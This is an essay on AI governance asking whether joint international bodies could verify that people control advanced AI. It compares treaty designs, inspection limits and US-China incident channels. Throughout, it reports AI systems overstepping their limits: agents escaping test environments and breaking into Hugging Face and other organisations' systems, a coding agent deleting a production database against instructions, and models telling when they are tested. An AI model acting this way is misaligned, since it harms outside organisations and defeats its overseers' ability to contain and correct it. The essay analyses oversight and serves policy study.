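# Whether International Joint Bodies Can Verify Human Control of Advanced AI

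## What a joint body would have to verify

International joint bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are organisations through which two or more states would jointly oversee the most advanced AI systems. Most exist only as proposals, which range from an emergency line between capitals to an international agency that could order a company to halt its work. The proposals respond to a worry that people may lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems as those systems grow more capable, and that such a failure in one country would affect others. To guard against this, a joint body would have to find out whether people are in control, and it is disputed whether it could do so inside countries and companies with strong reasons for secrecy.

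### Models, agents and self-improvement

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. Developers train it on examples instead of writing most of its rules by hand, and this training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. An AI system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as a chat window or a filter on its answers.

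A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the processing these chips do, measured in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so compute is the part of AI development that an outsider has the best chance of seeing.

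The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, works through tasks of many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had found such an agent inside its servers. The company's reconstruction, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), covered roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agent ran on OpenAI models that had broken out of an isolated testing environment while working on a test task, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

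A self-improving system does a substantial share of the work of building its successor or changing itself. Much of that work is ordinary engineering, such as writing training code, producing examples to learn from, running experiments and grading the results. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines, which would in turn design better ones. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Parts of this process, now called recursive self-improvement, also involve safety work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including in safety tests, so their own staff may struggle to understand and check the oversight. An outside inspector would start with less knowledge of the system than those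 staff have.

### Human control and its loss

People have control of an AI system if those with the authority to understand, correct and stop it can do so when they choose. Stopping it means halting every copy, so cutting the power to one building is not enough if someone has taken the weights elsewhere. A correction has to last after the engineers who made it have left. People need far less than a full theory of how the model works, but they have to understand it well enough to notice when something needs correcting. A working off switch is of little use if staff no longer look at what the system is doing, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls "passive" loss of control. In "active" loss of control, the system itself undermines the people in charge.

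*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. Other definitions differ in ways that would matter in a treaty, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus among those it compared. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the Singapore agenda uses a narrower definition, a system outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control".

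Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The incident arguably meets the European definition, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the Singapore definition, because people easily regained control. States that adopted the European definition would find breaches all the time, while those that adopted the Singapore definition might not record their first breach until no remedy was left.

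Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to get round this by speaking of degrees. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They rank outcomes by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrive at three degrees:

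- *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but that people can contain fairly easily. Its upper edge lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold that Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximal and permanent. Human extinction is the example they give.

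This vocabulary is useful, but it is a poor tool for measurement. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence in each scenario, so their chart cannot show an incident that did little damage but that nobody could stop, or a ruinous one that somebody stopped within the hour. A joint body would very much want to distinguish the two. Damage is also measured after it happens, while the body would be trying to learn whether people are in control before any happens.

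Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale based instead on warning signs, from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which the means of control have failed and corrective measures no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. A rival state would want to know something close to this, but it is hard to infer from a count of incidents, and most of the levels are defined by such counts.

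### Four jobs for a joint body

A joint body could watch, verify, decide or act, and proposals differ mainly in how many of these jobs they give it. Watching means collecting information, such as incident reports, satellite pictures and companies' disclosures. Verifying means gathering evidence that lets a distrustful party judge whether another is keeping a commitment. Deciding means choosing how to respond to the evidence, for example by pausing a training run. Acting means making that pause happen.

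A hotline, or incident channel, allows only limited monitoring because each state chooses what to tell the other. The United States and China agreed to set one up for AI in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. An inspectorate both monitors and verifies. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* recounts that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both cited the IAEA as a model for AI. Others decide how to respond to an inspector's findings. A joint command would monitor and verify, and would also decide on the response and order it, although someone on site would still have to carry it out.

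A joint body could do the later jobs without the earlier ones. For example, its member states could vote to halt a training run based on reports from their own spies, without an inspectorate, and the body would then have command without having verified anything.

Engineers and diplomats use the word "verify" differently. In the Singapore glossary, it means justifying the belief that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), which developers do for their own work with full access to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses it to mean showing one actor that another is complying with rules both have agreed, ideally without exposing either's most important secrets. The group points out that governments may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see rivals behaving similarly. To verify human control across a border, a joint body would need both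 an engineering result and a way to show it to people who do not trust the engineers.

### State X, State Y and three claims

Suppose State X declares a data centre of 100,000 AI chips, and the AI running there helps build its own successor by writing training code, producing training data and grading candidates for the next version. State Y, a rival, wants to know that people in X can stop the AI.

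If each chip in X's data centre has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's big AI projects, takes "large-scale" to mean thousands of chips in use for several months, so the site is clearly the kind that verification schemes are meant to cover.

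X could make three claims to Y about it, and discussions of AI verification often run them together:

- *The inventory claim*: X has no undeclared system of this kind.
- *The procedure claim*: X built the declared system, and runs it, by the agreed procedure.
- *The control claim*: people in X can in fact correct the system or stop it.

Most work on verification concerns what AI developers have and what procedures they follow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of a longer paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what governments would find useful to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. The last item comes closest to human control, but knowing what an AI can do doesn't establish whether people can control it. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief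 from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also covers whether developers have carried out safety testing properly, but even proper testing can give a wrong answer.

Even with the inventory and the procedure proved, Y would also need to know that people can correct and stop any system built and run by the agreed procedure before it could conclude that people in X are in control. Inspecting X cannot establish this, because it is a question about the science of AI that would remain open even if X were perfectly honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with checking compliance with technical rules, chiefly by identifying which models, data and code a developer used, and leaves the specification of rules that work to future research.

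The gap is much narrower in nuclear safeguards. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the IAEA's task as ensuring that nuclear technology is not used for military purposes, and an inventory provides most of the evidence needed for that task. As long as the uranium stays where the state declared it, nobody is making a bomb out of it. By contrast, X's 100,000 chips could all be where X said they were even if the operators had lost control of the system running on them.

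The Hugging Face break-in shows how the missing premise can fail. By OpenAI's account, the weakness in its testing environment was not new. Earlier models had run into the same obstacle and given up, but later ones got through. An inspector who approved that environment because it had held so far would have assessed the procedure correctly but misjudged what it guaranteed. The case is limited as evidence because people could still stop the agent after the boundary failed. Hugging Face detected and contained it. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the episode, along with others from the same summer, at Level 2 of its scale. A procedure that rival states designed for the purpose might also be stricter than OpenAI's test environment.

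One of the other episodes bears on the procedure claim, because it shows how State X could file a declaration in good faith and still be mistaken about its own data centre. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems. The test instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The earliest of the runs dated from April, and Anthropic began its review only after the Hugging Face disclosure in July.

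Conversely, X may break the agreement by skipping some of the agreed tests even though its engineers have full control of the system. The control claim also depends partly on the inventory claim, because a switch at the declared site can't stop a system running on a stolen or hidden copy of the weights.

Y could ask X to demonstrate the shutdown. If X's staff shut the system down while Y's inspectors watch, the inspectors learn that those staff could stop that version on that day. They learn less about whether a shutdown would work while the system was in the middle of a task that the shutdown would spoil. Some models can already tell when they are being tested, which the Singapore agenda lists among the current obstacles to safety testing. By the following month, the version the inspectors saw may also have helped build its replacement.

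There are three competing views on what states should set up. The first favours an inspectorate with the power to halt work, which would make it a joint command and give it all four jobs. Under the second, states would warn one another of serious incidents but leave every order to the governments concerned. The third would keep both verification and the shutdown switch under national command. The disagreement is partly about sovereignty, but much of it is about facts. If nobody can measure human control, an inspectorate can certify only the inventory and the procedure. A finding that lapses each time the system improves itself may be worth little by the time it reaches governments, and states will not admit inspectors who must learn secrets to do their work. The three camps also interpret the record of nuclear arms control, aviation and other shared systems differently, and they disagree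 about whether a joint body could reach a decision, and get someone in State X to carry it out, while the switch still worked.

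## The case for an international inspectorate with power to halt AI work

Supporters of an inspectorate that could halt AI work argue that borders do little to contain AI. Nine governments and nine AI companies agreed in November 2026 that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026). If State X loses control of the system in its data centre, the damage may fall on people in State Y, who had no say in the risk. On 23 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations (UN) to regulate their technology, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

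A state that worries about advanced AI still has little reason to pause alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. "If only cautious actors stop," Scher and colleagues write, "other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence", meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. These 2025 estimates are rough, but the argument holds as long as the lead is short compared with the decades that Scher and colleagues think the safety work could take.

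A mutual promise to stop would be enough if each side believed the other. Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips, which would give both a reason to cheat as a precaution. The case for inspectors rests on this distrust. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give a reason to let inspectors stop a training run midway. They argue that a system may improve so fast during training that an audit of the finished model would come too late.

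### Three designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals, including framework conventions, caps on compute and certification schemes. Three designs cover most of the range, and they differ mainly in who would keep building advanced AI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA to inspect projects that companies would continue to run. Hausenloy and colleagues would put all advanced work into one shared laboratory. Scher and colleagues would ban training the most advanced systems until the science of safety had caught up.

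| Design | Members | Powers | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues: an agency like the IAEA | Left open | Inspect, audit, test against safety standards | A project passes a threshold of capability or compute | Limits on deployment |
| Hausenloy and colleagues: one laboratory (MAGIC) | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | Sole right to develop advanced AI | A training run elsewhere above about 10^24 FLOP | National bans; export controls on chips |
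| Scher and colleagues: a treaty | Open to all states; the US and China govern at first | Register chips, approve and pause training, inspect suspected sites | Fixed limits on chips and FLOP | Economic sanctions, rising to disruption of the work |

The OpenAI proposal would disturb existing companies least. Its inspectors would also depend on the quality of the safety standards they were testing against.

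MAGIC's members would ban large training runs at home and have cloud-computing companies block them. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that these companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. Members would check one another's enforcement and keep chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. In exchange, members would share the laboratory's results, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. The laboratory would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and stop building whenever it could not prove the next step safe. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines the plan with a global cap on compute so that the laboratory would not be in a race.

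A single laboratory would have no rivals to inspect, but many members would still have to trust its reports about its own work. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, with isolated networks and scientists working in separate compartments. State Y might be a full member without having anyone inside the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that centralising safety research could slow it, and they don't address whether states would agree to the plan.

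Scher and colleagues set out theirs as a treaty text, with numbers that they call best guesses:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model. This limit is aimed at models that predate the treaty, many of which anyone can download.
- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance notice, with the code and the data open to supervised review. It also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
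- Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free of oversight.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to gather these clusters into such facilities and register them, and must then update the register at least every 90 days.

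State X's data centre, with 100,000 chips roughly as fast as an H100, is about 6,000 times the size that triggers registration. At 4 × 10^19 operations a second, it would pass the monitoring threshold in about four minutes and the prohibited one in about seven hours. By the draft's optimistic arithmetic, someone with 16 H100s would need a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited one. The two sets of limits therefore complement each other, because a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow to be of much use for a prohibited run.

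These limits are suitable only as long as training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year to give the same assurance, and to less than one after three, when inspectors would have to look for home computers. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and advised lowering it over time. By the same trend, that limit was about nine times more permissive when Scher and colleagues adopted it two years later.

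For this reason the draft treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The drawbacks they list for the treaty are lost benefits from better AI, the loss of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspection, and some risk that governments would abuse the new surveillance powers.

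### What the power to halt amounts to

On paper, the draft creates a joint command with all four jobs. A technical body would run the inspections and could order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" in a training run. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days.

But above the technical body is an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. On a plain reading, that includes an order to pause a run on the vetoing state's own soil. Inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus. If State X is one of the two, it can block both the pause and the inspection. Scher and colleagues took these challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's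 own council vote to stop it.

The veto does less harm before a run begins. A monitored run cannot start until inspectors from both countries have signed, so either side can prevent it by withholding its signature. Once the run is under way, the state that wants it to continue has the advantage. Scher and colleagues do not rely on the council alone. Under their draft, each of the two powers keeps its own intelligence effort and receives everything the technical body learns. The draft also allows states to act against a persistent violator, in which case the halt would come from a rival state rather than an inspectorate. It gathers chips into declared sites partly because they would be easier to disable there.

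None of this requires an inspector to certify that people control an advanced system. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore use a proxy that inspectors can count, the number of operations. In the earlier example, inspectors would check X's claims about its inventory and procedures. The control claim would be unnecessary because the treaty would keep the dangerous systems from being built.

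An inspectorate with the power to halt AI work would still have to judge whether AI is under human control. Someone has to recognise worrisome behaviour to pause a run, and someone has to decide when the ban can end. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending it include an established consensus that methods for making superintelligence safe are effective, and a record of success over several years. MAGIC would face the same judgement each time it wanted to build something more capable.

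A larger difficulty is that the draft treaty was written on the assumption that the most dangerous systems did not exist yet. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI could already automate much of AI development, controls would have to cover running models as well as training them, and would have to be more invasive. State X has such a system. The treaty would stop X from training a successor on 100,000 chips, but X could keep running its existing system. The treaty's ban on research also relies heavily on keeping in touch with researchers, and interviews and employment records are a poor check on research that an AI system carries out inside a data centre.

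### The call of September 2026

Political support since the summer of 2026 has grown for something weaker than an inspectorate with power to halt AI work. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories' first-hand knowledge of the work gives the letter some weight, but they asked for the means to slow down, not for a body that could order a slowdown. On 16 September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

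Governments acted a few days later. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other leaders by text message. Canada's Mark Carney, who has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, replied within ten minutes. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

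The signatories point to AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

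That institution would fall some way short of an inspectorate with power to halt work. To "enable" verification could mean employing inspectors or writing a manual for states that inspect one another. Passing a threshold would lead to a meeting. The text names no thresholds or penalties, and it commits states only to exploring the idea. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, described the leaders as urging "binding" measures, but the only comparably strong word in the text is "mandatory", which it applies to testing.

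The Finnish version lists signatories from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to the Slovak news report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

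Three of the absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, have since signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, which welcomes the September call as groundwork. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes cooperation on international governance.

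But the wording agreed in Paris was more cautious. Instead of an international institution, the signatories agreed on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and only for sharing news of incidents. The companies among them promised to build in ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but they would control these mechanisms themselves. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

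People who want tougher measures have responded politely but impatiently to the leaders' appeals. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the appeals but said the urgency required practical solutions. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the September call by asking for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

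### How far existing bodies reach

The European Union already has some of the powers that supporters of an inspectorate want. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

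The Commission may soon use these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, and in October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

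The dispute matters beyond these two cases because supporters of an inspectorate worry most about what happens inside a company before a model goes on sale, when it may already be helping to build the next one. If the lawyers are right, Europe's regulator has its strongest powers after that period. The exemption is hard to defend as policy when the agents in question broke into outsiders' computers, but it may still be the law. Even if the Commission won in court, its leverage over a foreign company would be access to the European market. It could keep a model from customers in 27 countries but could not order a data centre in California or Guangdong to stop training.

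The UN's new bodies on AI have no comparable powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write assessments that may inform policy but not prescribe it. It also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Neither body can demand data from a company or send an inspector to a data centre, and the Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI. The Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, is the only part of the UN that could order a state to stop an activity, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

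China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. When Premier Li Qiang presented the idea in July 2025, he said it would coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in the technology. His plan included no way for the organisation or another state to inspect a country's AI work, though an organisation with Chinese backing might eventually become a place to negotiate inspections.

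### States outside the treaty

The most common objection is that states which refused to join would carry on with AI work. Supporters answer that this would be difficult without chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, so members could cut off everyone else. Both MAGIC and the MIRI draft depend on this. Scher and colleagues would add inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then sanctions, and then whatever means states have "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues relies on trade. An international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI, and members would refuse goods that uncertified countries had made using AI.

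This is a good answer when the outsider is a country with few chips and no industry of its own. A very large data centre is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be difficult below 100. But they set a stricter standard than nuclear treaties have met. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but say that for superintelligence even one such case would be too many.

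The answer fails if the outsider is the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any agreement needs both countries, and that in 2025 neither was worried enough to sign one. They expect that to change once leaders understand the danger. Støre, who has been trying to persuade those leaders, summed up what he hears from the American president as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". The September signatories have some leverage because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their text does not suggest that they would use this leverage, and it would not affect the chips that both countries already have.

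## The case for shared warnings without shared command

Rival governments that would never admit inspectors might still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. Each government would keep control of every decision about its own AI, including when to shut it down, and would promise only to tell the other about serious incidents. Supporters think these warnings are worthwhile even between states racing each other, because one state could mistake another's AI accident for an attack.

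In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems, officials in Beijing would have found an American company's software there and had to guess why. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could misread a technical event as an attack. Chinese researchers express the same worry about cyber incidents involving AI in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and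 the U.S* (2026), a report from a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

If X called promptly, Y would have another explanation to consider. X's engineers could also tell Y which accounts the agent was using and how to block it, without anyone from Y having to enter X's data centre.

### When a leader would refuse

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) describes reciprocal warning as weaker than a cap on capability but still useful. Both sides can keep building whatever they like, with a lower risk of a damaging surprise.

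Daley thinks the bargain could appeal to both sides if they expect development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. Each would also have to care more about avoiding an emergency counter-mobilisation than about secrecy. In such an emergency, a state discovers that its rival is further ahead than it thought and rushes to respond.

The bargain fails if a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive. The state that is behind would still welcome warnings, but the leader would be giving its rival time to catch up.

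A simple formula, which is mine and not Daley's, describes the leader's choice. Let V be what a permanent lead is worth to X, and p the chance that hiding its work secures one. Let C be what X loses if Y finds out and mobilises, and q the chance of that. X does better by hiding its work when pV is greater than qC. If V is a hundred times C, X needs only a little over a 1% chance of a permanent lead to prefer secrecy, even if Y is certain to find out. (This ignores what X would gain from Y's warnings, which is probably little if Y is well behind.) A government that expects superintelligence to decide everything will put V very high. A system like the one in X's data centre, which helps build its own successor, also raises p, since it might turn a lead of months into one that Y could never close. This makes the bargain most likely to break down over the systems that people worry about most.

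Daley goes on to analyse an arrangement that is much more than a telephone line. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The secretariat would be an inspectorate, but it could not halt a run that a state had properly declared. Daley calls this a deliberately demanding case and doesn't claim that the two governments want it. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes. Other states that host chips and cloud services would also have to cooperate.

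A country that leads in AI discloses much less in an incident alert than in a declaration of its training runs. It can tell a rival that an agent has escaped without revealing how far ahead its next model is. This may be why the United States, which believes it is ahead and intends to stay there, has accepted alerts but shown no interest in declaring its training runs to China.

### The agreement of September 2026

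The current talks began when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. On the day of the White House summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not fully match.

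At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House wording below comes from its fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
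| Name of the forum | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Renaming AI | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

The difference in names is probably harmless. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. MIRI's draft treaty uses "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet. If officials read the White House text in that stricter sense, the channel would cover none of the incidents of 2026, but nobody seems to intend that reading.

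The two governments differ more seriously over where their talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China also launched its planned World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 countries in July 2026. Washington appears to want the incident channel as an alternative to global rules, while Beijing would like it to be a first step towards them. Both can support the channel, at least until someone proposes going beyond it.

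### What happened in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to lead to the two sides sharing methods of testing advanced models and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned the channel but not the testing.

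Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to strengthen communication about AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

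Whether the promised exchange took place therefore depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the phrase in the fact sheet referred to the Shenzhen summit itself. In that case, the exchange happened and produced an oral understanding about weapons. But if the two governments meant a working session between officials, there is no clear sign that one took place. According to EconoTimes, neither side had announced a separate date as of two days before the leaders met.

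The understanding about weapons is a step, but it concerns a different kind of human control. It resembles the pledge Xi and President Biden made in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. A person who approves every strike may be relying on a system that nobody can correct, and the AI in State X's data centre carries out no strikes for a person to approve. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

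Events in November gave some support to the idea that rivals can exchange warnings without becoming less competitive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The leaders discussed AI anyway, and Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military use. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

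### Who answers, what counts and what follows

The channel has little substance so far. The governments have not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. When the White House released its text, Berkowitz (2026) asked in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* what would count as an incident, and EconoTimes found the same gaps seven weeks later.

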